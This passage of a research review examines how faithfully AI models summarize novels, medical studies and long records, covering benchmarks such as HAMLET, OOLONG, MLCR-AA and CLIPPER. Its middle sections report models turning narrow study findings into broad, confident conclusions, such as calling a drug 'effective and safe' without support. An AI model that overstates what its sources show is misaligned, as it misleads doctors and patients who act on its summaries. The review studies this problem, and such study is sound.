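Ou and Lapata also had the models summarize each document in a single pass. On books, the larger model scored 35.2 on PRISMA this way, seven points lower than with plain merging. But the models could take in at most 128,000 tokens and the average book had 133,000, so the researchers had to cut many of the books short, and a summary made without the ending is bound to omit some important facts. In the hand check of one novel, 60.0% of claims were correct with the single pass and 59.1% with plain merging.

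No study from 2026 seems to have had one model summarize the same books both from the full text and by merging summaries of parts, and then had readers check the claims. Recent work on famous novels mostly skips merging because the models can now read a whole novel at once. The longest book in *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* is *The Count of Monte Cristo*, at close to 600,000 tokens, and both models in that study accept a million tokens. *Attention Flows* likewise uses only models that can take in every novel it covers whole.

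Merging is still common for models with shorter inputs. In *CourtPressGER* (2025), a collection of German court rulings and press releases about them, GPT-4o read each ruling whole, while smaller models had to merge summaries of its parts. *BookAsSumQA* (2025) also describes an alternative, incremental updating, in which a model keeps one running summary and revises it after each chunk. In principle, the model can then use a late chapter to correct an early statement about someone's motive. But it can correct only what is still in its summary, and the clues to Ruth's motive would have been lost here too.

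*Structure-Exploiting Hierarchical Retrieval for Long Narrative Documents* (2026), the nearest comparison from that year, tested question answering rather than summarization. Its search method uses a document's structure to find relevant text. On articles of 5,000 to 7,000 tokens, a model given only about a quarter of the text, selected by this method, did as well as one given all of it. On novels, the method was slightly better than ordinary search for questions that combine information from many places, and worse for questions about a single fact. This is another sign that a set-up that suits broad claims may do less well with details, but it is only weak evidence about whether merged summaries are less faithful.

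### Are broad statements wrong more often?

The failures above don't establish whether broad statements are the least reliable part of a summary. Testing this requires the number of faithful claims of each type as well as counts of errors by type, such as Kim and colleagues'.

The published claims about *Divine Rivals* allow a rough guess at how often high-level claims are unfaithful, which the study doesn't report. The five summaries of the novel contain about 113 claims. Depending on how strictly one counts, 12 to 17 of these (11% to 15%) are high-level, meaning that they concern the novel's themes, its setting, its main character or how the story is told. If the other 25 books were similar, the study's 36 high-level errors would mean that 8% to 11% of high-level claims were unfaithful, compared with 6.5% of all claims.

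So broad claims may have been wrong somewhat more often. The evidence for this is weak because it rests on one fantasy novel and the share of broad claims varied a lot between models. If broad claims were more common in the other books, the difference could vanish or reverse.

Wu and colleagues' readers listed the faults they saw roughly in order of frequency and severity. Confusion between characters came first, often with one character's actions credited to another, and failure to generalize came further down. This ranking doesn't settle the question either, because a model that rarely makes broad statements has few chances to get them wrong.

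Nobody seems to have asked people who read whole books to judge a set of claims, and then sorted all the claims, including the faithful ones, by breadth.

### HAMLET: statements sorted by level of detail

The closest attempt is HAMLET, an automated test that Deng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs*, built from 16 recent novels of about 100,000 tokens each. It works as follows:

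1. The researchers cut the novels into 407 chunks of about 4,000 tokens.
2. For each chunk, GPT-4o drew up two sets of key facts, an analytical one about meaning and character and a narrative one about events. Each set has three levels: roots (the main points of the chunk), branches (the ideas or events that support them) and leaves (specific details).
3. GPT-4o removed facts that were unsupported, speculative or trivial, and wrote one question for each set, 814 in all.
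4. Six models received a whole novel with one question at a time and wrote a summary in reply.
5. GPT-4o checked which key facts each summary contained (recall) and whether the chunk supported each sentence (faithfulness).

Three graduate students in language processing checked samples of this work, with 600 cases for recall and 600 for faithfulness. GPT-4o's verdicts matched theirs 98.1% of the time for recall and 91.6% for faithfulness. Majority votes by Amazon Mechanical Turk workers matched theirs 86.8% and 67.8% of the time.

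The table shows the average results for the six models.

| Level | Recall, analytical | Recall, narrative | Faithfulness, analytical | Faithfulness, narrative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root | 85% | 87% | 57.5% | 50.1% |
| Branch | 50% | 52% | 57.1% | 55.8% |
| Leaf | 17% | 25% | 59.0% | 59.7% |
| Sentences that match no key fact | – | – | 45.6% | 27.4% |

The models had far higher recall for main points than for details. This is partly because any summary should favor main points, and partly because of how the questions were written. One published question, about how certain events illustrate the themes of vulnerability, trust and commitment, gives away most of the main point.

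The models were also most likely to include details from the end of a novel. Claude 3.5 Sonnet included 38% of the narrative details from the last fifth of the books and 25% to 28% of those from the other parts. This finding fits what Kim and colleagues' readers noticed about Claude 3 Opus and is based on many more cases.

Faithfulness hardly varied by level for analytical questions. For narrative questions, sentences that matched a root were 7 to 12 points less faithful than those that matched a leaf in all six models. Deng and colleagues conclude that errors occur largely regardless of level. The narrative gap looks too consistent to dismiss, but it doesn't show that claims about a whole book are wrong more often.

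A root is the main point of about ten pages, not of a novel. More importantly, GPT-4o checked the sentences against only the chunk, while the models had read the entire book. If a model answered a question about chapter 3 and correctly added something from chapter 20, GPT-4o would probably have marked the sentence as unsupported. Broad sentences are more likely to draw on other chapters, so this alone could produce the gap.

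Deng and colleagues classed 95% of the errors as additions that the text did not support and 5% as distortions of something in it. When they gave a GPT-4o checker the full novel, its agreement with the graduate students on faithfulness fell to 52.9%. The checker may have struggled with so much text, but it may also have found support in chapters that the students had not considered.

HAMLET also leaves out some of the broad errors that matter most. It counts a sentence as a root sentence only if the sentence matches one of the roots GPT-4o listed. A sentence that gets the main point completely wrong will match none of them and end up in the bottom row of the table, along with invented details. That row has the lowest faithfulness by far, and nobody has sorted its sentences by breadth.

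A later test, *Rate-distortion Assessment for Hierarchical Content Summarization* (2026), also grades summaries at several levels of detail. It uses a hierarchy that GPT-5.2 built, but its sources are 300 fairly short passages, so it can't supply the missing evidence about whole books.

In one of HAMLET's smaller experiments, Deng and colleagues compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with a version trained to reason before answering. The reasoning version was 19 points more faithful on root sentences and 14 points more faithful on branch sentences, with no change on leaves, but its recall fell by 5 to 9 points at all three levels. The experiment tested only one pair of models on 316 questions, and the doubts about how GPT-4o judged broad sentences apply here too. If the result holds more generally, training models to reason has improved the faithfulness of broad statements more than that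 of detailed ones, and any gap between the two may be smaller in current models.

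## AI summaries of scientific papers: conclusions broader than the study supports

A doctor or patient may well act on a summary of a medical study, especially on its conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, tested whether models keep such conclusions as narrow as they are in the original paper. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, 4,300 of abstracts (the short overviews that open papers) and 600 of full articles.

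The sources were 200 abstracts, half from leading medical journals and half from general journals such as *Nature*, and 100 full articles about clinical studies. Each full article also had a human-written summary from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest in which experts report new research to doctors. Coders labelled a text "generalized" if it presented the study's results in at least one of these ways:

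- **As a generic**, a statement about a whole category with no quantifier, such as "parental warmth is protective".
- **In the present tense**, which extends a finding about the people studied to people now.
- **As advice**, for example that doctors should recommend a treatment.

A summary counted as overgeneralized if it drew a generalized conclusion and its source did not. A third coder, who did not know which texts came from models, agreed closely with the first two on a sample of 100.

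### Rates by model

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 80 had no generalized conclusion. The table shows how many of those 80 the newer models broadened.

| Model | Plain request for a summary | Request that also asked for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71 (89%) | 73 (91%) |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 (60%) | 61 (76%) |
| DeepSeek | 29 (36%) | 67 (84%) |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26 (33%) | Not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 (28%) | Not tested |
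| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 (18%) | 8 (10%) |

Peters and Chin-Yee give a lower range, 26% to 73%, for Llama 3.3, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek. They subtract the summaries that were narrower than their source, then divide by all 100 abstracts. The general science abstracts were a weaker test because 88 of the 100 were already generalized.

For full articles, the researchers compared summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with the human summaries. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). Both the paper's abstract and Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* describe such conclusions as about five times more likely, which overstates the difference. If 30% of the human summaries had a generalized conclusion, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 68% of the models'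 summaries did, a little over twice as many. The ratio ranged from about 2 for one version of GPT-4 Turbo to 29 for DeepSeek. The comparison did not include the Claude models, which did well on abstracts.

Giving the models the full article doesn't seem to have reduced overgeneralization. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 9 times as high in ChatGPT-4o's summaries of abstracts as in the abstracts, and 24 times as high in its summaries of full articles as in the articles. For DeepSeek, the ratios were about 3 and 41. The two tests used different sources and slightly different prompts, so the comparison suggests but doesn't establish that full articles made the problem worse. Still, in the full-article test, the models had the exclusions and limitations in their input and wrote broad conclusions anyway.

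### Newer models and requests for accuracy

Peters and Chin-Yee concluded that newer models tended to overgeneralize more. Llama is the clearest case because they ran both versions with the same settings. Llama 2 gave generalized conclusions for 51 of the 100 medical abstracts, and Llama 3.3 did so for 89. Claude's count rose from 19 to 31 to 40 across three versions, although none differed significantly from the abstracts. The GPT models fit the pattern less well, with 50 for GPT-4 Turbo, 65 for ChatGPT-4o and 41 for ChatGPT-4.5. The researchers suspect that people who rate answers during training prefer confident, widely applicable ones, but they did not test this.

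Telling a model not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion, though the estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). But Claude 3.5 Sonnet generalized less when given this instruction. Peters and Chin-Yee compare the effect to people thinking of a pink elephant after being told not to. Another possible explanation is that the instruction produced longer summaries, which had more room for a broad statement. One such statement is enough to label a whole summary generalized, and the analysis did not adjust for length.

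### Why a matching sentence is not enough

Deciding whether a study supports a summary's broader conclusion requires reading much more of the paper than comparing the tense of two sentences does. The methods section describes who took part and whom the researchers excluded, the results may differ between groups, and the researchers usually discuss limitations near the end. Any of these can narrow the conclusion.

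One of the summaries, by ChatGPT-3.5, states that caffeinated coffee "does not significantly increase" a type of extra heartbeat, whereas the source reported this finding in the past tense. The trial had 100 healthy volunteers. *Acute effects of caffeine withdrawal on headache among regular caffeinated coffee drinkers*, a later analysis of the trial's data, reports that it excluded people who had a history of heart failure or atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), had pacemakers or took certain heart drugs. The claim is therefore least supported for people with heart problems, who have the most reason to care about it.

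A reader who spot-checks a conclusion will probably look in the abstract, where researchers may state their case most confidently. For *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had a model rate how strongly different sections of about 14,000 articles from eight journals stated the main result. The discussion section had the weakest claims in six of the journals, all except the humanities and social science ones. One model produced all the ratings and no human checked them, so they are only a rough guide.

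### A worked example: lifestyle and diabetes

*Modifiable risk factors and long term risk of type 2 diabetes* (Yang, Qian and colleagues, 2022) followed 4,275 American nurses who had had diabetes during pregnancy. Over about 28 years, 924 of them developed type 2 diabetes. The researchers counted how many of five favourable factors each woman had: a body mass index below 25, a good diet, regular exercise, moderate drinking and not smoking. They concluded in the abstract that each additional factor "was associated with" a lower risk, even among women who were overweight or had a higher genetic risk.

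ChatGPT-4o, summarizing the abstract, wrote that "every additional healthy lifestyle choice significantly lowers the risk" of the disease, whatever a woman's weight or genetic predisposition. A sentence in the abstract's conclusion seems to confirm this, but the full article narrows almost every part of the claim. The hazard ratios in the table compare how quickly two groups developed the disease, and a ratio of 1 means no difference.

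| Part of the claim | What the article shows |
|---|---|
| "Every additional" choice | Women with one factor did about as badly as women with none (hazard ratio 0.94, 95% confidence interval 0.59 to 1.49). The risk was clearly lower only with two or more. |
| "Healthy lifestyle choice" | Smoking had no significant link with diabetes. Moderate drinking counted as a favourable factor, but not drinking at all did not. |
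| "Lowers the risk" | The researchers observed the women's habits and did not assign them, so other differences between the women may explain part of the result. |
| Regardless of weight | Among overweight women, the risk was clearly lower only for those with all four of the other factors. |
| Regardless of genetic predisposition | The researchers had usable genetic data for 1,372 women, all of them white. |

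The claim is still right about the general pattern. Women with all five factors had a risk more than 90% lower than women with none, and the trend across the groups was strong. Only 83 women had no favourable factors at the start, so the study can't rule out a benefit from the first one either. Yang and colleagues also cite a trial in which a lifestyle programme halved the risk among women with the same history, which makes it more plausible that diet and exercise lower the risk.

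But the summary could lead a woman who wants to know what to change to expect that quitting smoking would protect her from diabetes, which this study does not show. ChatGPT-4o was given only the abstract, and the smoking result is in the body of the article, so the summary could not have included it. The abstract did contain some of the other limits, including the hazard ratio of 0.94.

### How much depends on verb tense

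Peters and Chin-Yee's measure of overgeneralization depends heavily on grammar. In their detailed counts for the four older models, the number of summaries that overgeneralized equals the number that switched from past to present tense, for every model and prompt. Generics are in the present tense by definition, so the overall label seems to depend only on tense. Unwarranted advice, probably the most dangerous of the three types of overgeneralization, was rare. The older models added advice in 40 of 1,600 summaries and removed it in 58. Peters and Chin-Yee did not publish this breakdown for the newer models.

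Many readers may not notice a change of tense. Clelland and Haigh (2025), in *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research*, showed 101 adults different versions of real health headlines. Readers thought that "exercise helps teens" and "exercise helped teens" applied equally widely. Adding "some" was the only change that made a headline seem slightly narrower.

In a larger study, *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) found that tense does matter. They asked 432 people and two chatbots to rate how widely research conclusions apply on a five-point scale. Past-tense versions scored 0.36 points lower on average than generics. Psychologists and biomedical researchers distinguished more sharply between the two than laypeople did, which may help explain why Clelland and Haigh found no effect among the general public.

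The same survey gives another reason to doubt the coding. When asked how best to report a finding, 64% of the people chose "this study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment". Only 6% chose "XYZ is an effective treatment", which ChatGPT-5 chose 52% of the time. Yet Peters and Chin-Yee's published examples of overgeneralization include a sentence of the kind most people preferred. In it, Llama 3.3 wrote that a study "suggests" one drug "is more effective" than another.

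The percentages in the first table therefore probably overstate how often a summary would mislead a typical reader. But some summaries changed much more than the tense. One abstract reported that dulaglutide, at two specific weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting their body mass index. Llama 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group. This summary omits the doses and the time limit, and the conclusion it was based on doesn't mention safety.

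### Scientists overgeneralize too

Researchers often write broad conclusions themselves. *Hasty generalizations and generics in medical research* (Peters, Sherling and Chin-Yee, 2024) reviewed 533 studies in four leading medical journals. In 52.5% of them, the researchers made claims not limited to the countries they had studied. These studies did not have larger or more nationally varied samples than the rest, and only about a tenth gave reasons why the results might hold elsewhere.

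Scientists' own exaggerations don't explain this result, because Peters and Chin-Yee compared each summary with its source, so merely repeating an exaggeration did not count as overgeneralizing. The expert summaries in *NEJM Journal Watch* were not significantly broader than the articles, so a short summary doesn't have to overgeneralize.

The objection is stronger for summaries of abstracts. The 2024 review found at least one generalized claim in 53.5% of full articles, whereas only 20% of the medical abstracts in the later study had one. The samples differ, but both came from the same four journals. Researchers often seem to include a broad claim in an article but leave it out of the abstract. Some summaries that went beyond the abstract may therefore match a claim elsewhere in the article, and only someone who has read the whole article can tell which ones.

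Another objection, made by Grawitch in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, is that what counts as a mistake depends on what a summary is for. Someone deciding whether to take up exercise has little use for a list of exclusion criteria. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that broad statements can make science easier to follow, but argue that a person who asks only for a summary should get conclusions with the same scope as the source's. That seems right for medicine, where a doctor may have to decide whether a finding applies to a particular patient. A few extra words, such as "in a study of American nurses", would often be enough to make the scope clear.

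### Certainty in newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the study with the leading models of 2026. The nearest follow-up, *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026), measured whether models change how certain a claim sounds. That is a related but different error, since a summary can keep the word "may" and still omit that all the participants were nurses.

Belem and colleagues had five models summarize or otherwise rewrite 500 abstracts. Depending on the model, 11% to 23% of the claims became more certain, and increases in certainty were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. In radiology reports, only 2% to 5% of sentences changed in either direction. The researchers used another model to judge the changes and had checked its judgements against people's only for single sentences. People often disagreed about which of two sentences sounded more certain.

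Most of the five models were small. The researchers tested some larger models on single sentences, asking them to rewrite scientific findings as news. Claude Opus 4.7 worded 32% of the findings with more certainty than the original, compared with 50% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The figure was 15% for GPT-5.4 and 50% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Better models have evidently not eliminated the problem, though a news style encourages confident wording and an ordinary summary may not.

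The two studies had conflicting results on whether lowering a model's temperature, which controls how random its wording is, makes summaries more faithful. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend setting it to zero because this cut the odds of a generalized conclusion by 76%, but Belem and colleagues found that the same setting made certainty errors more common. When Belem and colleagues told models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original certainty, the share of news rewrites with altered certainty fell from 64% to 42%, and increases in certainty no longer clearly outnumbered decreases. A specific instruction about certainty may work better than a general request for accuracy, but many errors remained.

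### Legal judgments

Neither study compared how often models get conclusions and details wrong, so they can't show which errors are more common. *Summarisation of German Judgments in conjunction with a Class-based Evaluation* (2025) comes a little closer. Five legal experts graded summaries by type of error, with legal reasoning as a separate category. Many of the summaries with faulty reasoning came from LexRank, an older program that copies sentences from the source. The researchers assume that each copied sentence was correct and that the error arose from reading the sentences together. If so, checking the summary one sentence at a time would not have revealed the error.

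However, the experts disagreed somewhat about what counts as an error in legal reasoning. They attributed this mainly to inaccurate wording in the summaries, which was also the most common cause of disagreement about short stories.

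## OOLONG: questions about frequency and change across a long text

To check a claim such as "complaints rose over the year" or "she mostly acts alone", a reader has to find every relevant item in the source, categorize each one, and count them. A reader who understands every passage can still reach the wrong verdict by skipping or misjudging a few items.

### How a few errors reverse a close count

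Suppose a politician's diary has 200 entries, each about one decision. She made 104 of the decisions alone and 96 with colleagues, so a summary that says she mostly acts alone is faithful, but only just. A model that labels 95% of the entries correctly makes ten errors. If the errors cancel out, it still finds that she made most decisions alone, but if all ten are solo decisions labelled as joint, it counts only 94 solo decisions and wrongly rejects the summary.

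| Solo decisions labelled joint | Joint decisions labelled solo | Resulting count (solo to joint) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 104 to 96 |
| 6 | 4 | 102 to 98 |
| 7 | 3 | 100 to 100 |
| 8 | 2 | 98 to 102 |

If errors in both directions were equally likely, the count would be reversed only about 5% of the time. But labelling errors often share a cause. For example, the politician may mention her dinner companions on days when she decided something alone, and the model may mistake them for advisers. If each error has a four in five chance of being in that direction, the count is reversed about two-thirds of the time.

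Missed entries have the same effect. A checker who overlooks nine solo decisions and no joint ones gets 95 to 96. If the true split were 100 to 99, one misread entry would reverse it. Lopsided results are much safer, since misreading ten entries in the same direction would only change 130 to 70 into 120 to 80.

Fetching the best-matching passages can't settle such a claim. Searching for "decided alone" or "agreed with colleagues" returns the entries that most plainly match the phrase. Twenty entries from either search would be real evidence, but wouldn't show which kind is more common. Even in a random sample of twenty entries from this diary, the less common kind would be in the majority about a third of the time.

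### What the questions ask

Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues (2025), in *Oolong*, tested models on questions of this sort. The synthetic part of their test, OOLONG-synth, strings together short texts from existing collections, such as text messages, news headlines and film reviews. Each entry has a date and a user number but no label, so the model has to work out for itself whether a message is spam or a review is positive. The researchers wanted to test how well models combine entries, not how well they judge difficult ones, so they removed the few entries that two weaker models both got wrong. The documents run from 1,000 to 4 million tokens, with 400 test questions at each length. The questions come in three kinds:

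- Counting questions ask how many entries have a certain label, or which of two labels is more common.
- User questions ask the same about particular users, or which user has the most entries with a certain label.
- Timeline questions ask about change, for example whether a label was more common before a given date than after it, or in which month it first outnumbered another.

The other part, OOLONG-real, uses transcripts of *Critical Role*, an unscripted show in which a group plays Dungeons & Dragons. Fans have recorded the dice rolls and spells in each episode by hand, and their records supply the correct answers. Each document contains one to 24 episodes, or 55,000 to 1.3 million tokens. The questions include how often a character rolled the dice, which type of roll was most common, and how many spells the players had cast by the end of a given episode.

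These transcripts don't divide neatly into entries. Players may discuss one roll for many turns, and sometimes take a roll back. In one scene, a player rolls for an attack, undoes the move because of a mistake and rolls again. The two rolls should count as one, so a checker who counts each roll as it comes up will get the wrong total.

Most answers in OOLONG-synth are simply right or wrong, but a number can earn partial credit:

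score = 0.75^|correct number − given number|

An answer that is off by one scores 0.75. In the diary example, answering 98 solo decisions instead of 104 would score about 0.18, and answering that joint decisions were more common would score zero. For OOLONG-real, *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) describes a similar procedure that also gives partial credit for lists that overlap with the correct one.

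### Scores by length of text

The table shows average scores, in percent, for eight of the 20 models that Bertsch and colleagues tested. The first three score columns are for OOLONG-synth and the last two are for OOLONG-real.

| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 | 128,000 | One episode (55,000) | Three episodes (175,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91 | 82 | 62 | 65 | 54 |
| GPT-5 | 86 | 76 | 46 | 59 | 37 |
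| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74 | 56 | 48 | 51 | 27 |
| GPT-5 mini | 85 | 65 | 41 | 50 | 24 |
| o3 | 87 | 63 | 37 | 51 | 26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88 | 57 | 25 | 60 | 47 |
| GPT-5.2 | 62 | 47 | 23 | 46 | 25 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 14 | 13 | 12 | 48 | 21 |

Only Gemini 3 Pro scored above 50% on OOLONG-synth at 128,000 tokens. Timeline questions were consistently the hardest in the synthetic part. In the transcripts, the hardest questions were about the most or least common roll or spell. Claims that use "increasingly" or "mostly" depend on the same kinds of judgements about change and frequency.

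Some of the low scores come from missing answers rather than wrong ones. DeepSeek R1 often started labelling the entries one by one and ran out of tokens before answering. At 256,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to answer 64% of the synthetic questions for the same reason. GPT-5.2 often declined to answer, attempting only 32% of the questions at that length and getting 53% of those right, while the older GPT-5 attempted 83% and got 45% right. A refusal is better than a wrong count for someone checking a summary, so the scores probably understate how useful GPT-5.2 would be as a checker.

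Models that find things very well in a long text can still be poor at these questions. Sandlund (2026), in *Trained Agentic Context Management*, gave GPT-5.4 whole documents of 10,000 to 320,000 tokens. On RULER, which mostly tests finding planted items, it scored 93% to 95% at every length. On OOLONG-synth, its score fell from 72% to 48% as the documents got longer. Sandlund used only 30 OOLONG questions per length, but the decline was fairly steady. The problem of finding things may now be nearly solved. The programmer Simon Willison reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% at 256,000 to 512,000 tokens on an OpenAI test that requires picking out one of eight similar passages.

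Search lowered scores on the transcripts, much as it did for claims about novels that can only be checked against the whole book. With a keyword search tool and a few steps to use it, GPT-5 scored 16 points lower on one episode and 18 points lower on two than when it read the transcripts directly.

### Mislabelling or miscounting

To find out which step goes wrong, Bertsch and colleagues gave four models the correct label for every synthetic entry. Scores rose by only 0.8 to 10.9 points, and the labels didn't consistently help more in longer documents. So most errors must have come from picking out the right entries and adding them up.

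That result holds for entries that the researchers chose because they were easy to label. Whether a character acts alone is often harder to judge than whether a text message is spam, so labelling errors like those in the diary example would probably matter more for the claims in a real summary.

### Letting a model call itself

If a model can label one entry but loses track of thousands, an obvious remedy is to give it a few entries at a time and leave the counting to a program. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, describe a general way to do this:

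1. A program stores the text outside the model. The main model sees only how long it is and how it begins.
2. The main model writes code that looks at parts of the text and cuts it into pieces.
3. The code sends each piece to a model with an instruction, such as to label every entry in it.
4. The code saves the replies and can count them. The main model sees only a short part of any output, so its own input doesn't fill up.
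5. The main model then writes more code or gives its answer.

Two studies compared this method with others on OOLONG-synth. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (Lumer, Paul and colleagues, 2026) used 199 questions on documents of all lengths. *LongHarness Bench* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used 50 questions and a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In the table, the first column of scores comes from Zhang, Kraska and Khattab's own 50 questions, the second from *Recursive Agent Harnesses*, and the third from *LongHarness Bench*. A coding agent is a model that works on stored files by writing and running code.

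| Method | GPT-5, 131,000 tokens | GPT-5, 1,000 to 4 million tokens | GPT-5.6 Sol, 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text in one prompt | 44% | 59% | 64% |
| Recursive language model | 56% to 58% | 64% | 78% |
| The same without calls on the pieces | 36% | – | – |
| Coding agent | 52% | 72% | 74% and 86% (two agents) |
| Sub-agents that read the entries | – | 81% | – |

The last row shows Lumer and colleagues' own system, which gives each piece to a full agent that can run code and search files. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in place of GPT-5, the system scored 89.8%, which seems to be the highest published result on OOLONG-synth. Claude Sonnet 4.5 dates from 2025. The leading models of late 2026 may well do better, but they appear to have no OOLONG scores yet.

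### Whether the gain comes from reading or counting

Code alone had mixed results in Zhang, Kraska and Khattab's test. When GPT-5 could write programs but not call a model on pieces of the text, it had to sort entries by keyword and scored lower than when it read the whole text. Qwen3-Coder, an open model, scored higher with code alone (43.5%) than with the whole text (36%). Also allowing model calls raised GPT-5's score by 20 points, or ten of the 50 questions, and Qwen3-Coder's by at most 4.5 points. Having a model read the entries therefore seems to help, though how much depends on the model.

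Code appears to contribute more in Lumer and colleagues' comparison. Their coding agent mostly labelled entries by matching patterns in the wording, and it still scored 13 points higher than GPT-5 given the whole text. Part of that lead comes from GPT-5's input limit rather than from counting, because about a third of the documents were longer than the 272,000 tokens it can take in. Having sub-agents read the entries then added almost ten points (95% confidence interval 4 to 15).

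Sandlund's system splits up the reading but doesn't use code to count. A small model passes parts of the document to copies of itself, and the copies combine their counts in words. After training for this, the model roughly matched GPT-5.4 on documents of 80,000 tokens or more, with scores of 46% to 56%. Those scores are impressive for a small model but far below those of the best systems that count with code. The models and questions differ, so the gap is only suggestive.

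These results suggest that the gain depends both on having the models read all the entries, a few at a time, and on having a program keep the tally. The models are probably no more accurate on any single entry than before.

This works so well on OOLONG-synth because its entries are independent. In a transcript or a novel, the line that cancels a dice roll may be in a different piece from the roll, and a model reading either piece alone would find nothing wrong. No comparably high score seems to have appeared for OOLONG-real.

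### From set questions to claims in a summary

OOLONG measures how well models answer set questions, not how often their summaries make wrong claims about frequency. A model may write "mostly" in a summary without counting anything, and nobody seems to have measured how often that word is accurate.

Preset questions also define what to count. A checker given the claim "she mostly acts alone" has to decide whether phoning someone for advice makes a decision joint, and whether minor choices count as much as major ones. Two careful checkers could disagree on these points and get opposite results from a 104-to-96 split without miscounting.

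Summaries are easier to check in other ways. They use "more" or "mostly" more often than an exact count, and a small miscount usually doesn't change whether such a claim appears true. With GPT-5, Lumer and colleagues' system scored 89% on questions about which of two things was more common, but 69% on questions that asked for a number. The researchers attribute much of that gap to credit lost for small miscounts.

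### MLCR-AA: change and absence in medical records

Wisedocs, a company that works with medical records for insurance claims, built a test with written answers, which are closer to a summary. The current version, described in *MLCR v1.1* (2026), has ten invented patients, each with 50 to 150 summaries of medical visits totaling 25,000 to 64,000 tokens. One question asks what the changing assessments across four neurosurgical consultations suggest about why surgery became less of an option. Another asks whether anyone formally documented that the patient refused surgery, and a complete answer must state that no one did.

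The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a version called MLCR-AA. It uses 60 of the harder questions, which Wisedocs keeps private. Three models judge each answer. To pass, an answer must be accurate, complete, and no more than five times as long as a human expert's. It is accurate if nothing in it is wrong, and complete if it includes the important reasoning steps and enough specific evidence.

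In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA* page listed Claude Fable 5.2 as the best model overall, with a pass rate of only 43.9%. GPT-6.2 Sol had the highest accuracy score, 98.9%, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the highest completeness score, 64.8%. The best models can evidently avoid false statements about a long record, but they often leave out something the answer needs. For a question about change, that could be the one visit when the doctors changed their minds. An answer that omits it may contain no false claim and still mislead readers about how the case developed.

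The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because the judge models don't always agree. When Wisedocs first compared two of them on the harder questions, they agreed about accuracy only 12.9% of the time. Clearer instructions and checks against the record raised agreement to 62.3%. Some judge models had also tended to pass answers that were right overall but wrong about particular visits or dates.

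## CLIPPER and later systems: models that check claims about a whole book

Most of the checkers described so far were general-purpose models that received a claim and some instructions. A model trained for the job might do better, but training it takes thousands of claims known to be true or false. People who had read the books wrote NoCha's claims for about $1.70 each. A model can write claims for a few cents each, but if models can't reliably check claims about a novel, they may not be able to correctly label the claims they write either.

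CLIPPER, a method Pham and colleagues published in 2025, has a model write claims about a book from an outline, which is far easier to keep track of than the full text.

### From outlines to 19,000 claims

Pham and colleagues collected 479 public-domain works of fiction, with an average length of 90,000 tokens, and processed them in four steps:

1. Claude outlined every chapter, giving a one-sentence synopsis, up to seven events and a list of characters. GPT-4o also summarized each book. The outlines were about a tenth as long as the books.
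2. Claude picked two or three related events and joined them in a one-sentence true claim. The events came from a single chapter for a "chapter-level" claim and from at least two chapters for a "book-level" claim.
3. Claude changed one detail to make a false version, and wrote out the reasoning for each verdict, with the chapters where the events happen.
4. Models removed duplicates, which made up 59% of the claims, and the 2% that the outlines didn't support.

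This left about 19,000 claims, of which 16,000 were used for training. The model was trained to produce the reasoning and the verdict from the full book and a claim. It therefore had to find the events in the text of the book, while the model that wrote the claim had needed only the outline.

The researchers also had Claude write claims directly from whole books and found only 27% of them free of faults, compared with 83% of the claims written from outlines. Most of the improvement came from fewer duplicates, fewer wrong chapter references and fewer claims that gave away where the evidence was. The share of invalid claims hardly changed, going from 11.5% to 9.1% (six claims in each sample). Some of the answers marked correct in CLIPPER's test are therefore probably wrong.

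### What "book-level" means here

The instructions for writing claims ruled out interpretation and speculation. Pham and colleagues chose Claude for the outlines because GPT-4o tended to interpret events instead of reporting them. The filtering instructions included an example of a claim to reject, in which a character's secrecy "reveals the challenges" in a friendship.

A typical book-level claim is that Costigan saves Clio twice, once from Roger's planetoid and once, with a stolen spaceship, from a city of the Nevians. In the false version, the city belongs to someone else. To check the claim, a reader needs two scenes from different parts of the book but doesn't have to judge a theme or a character's development.

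At least one broader claim got through, that "Jacques consistently uses pastoral themes to express his love for Belle-bouche" in John Esten Cooke's *The Youth of Jefferson*. The claim includes two examples, and a trained model accepted it after citing one scene in chapter 2 and another in chapter 17. The researchers present this answer as an improvement because the untrained model cited no chapters. But two scenes can't show that Jacques does this consistently, and the untrained model had noted that the pattern would need to hold throughout the text. A model trained on claims that two scenes can settle may learn to stop after two scenes even when a claim covers the whole book.

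### Large gains on one test and small gains on the other

The table shows pair accuracy, for which guessing gives 25%. ProLong is a version of Llama adapted to long texts.

| Model | CLIPPER's own test | NoCha |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 27.9% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after training | 76.0% | 32.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, before training | 51.0% | 24.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, after training | 73.9% | 32.4% |
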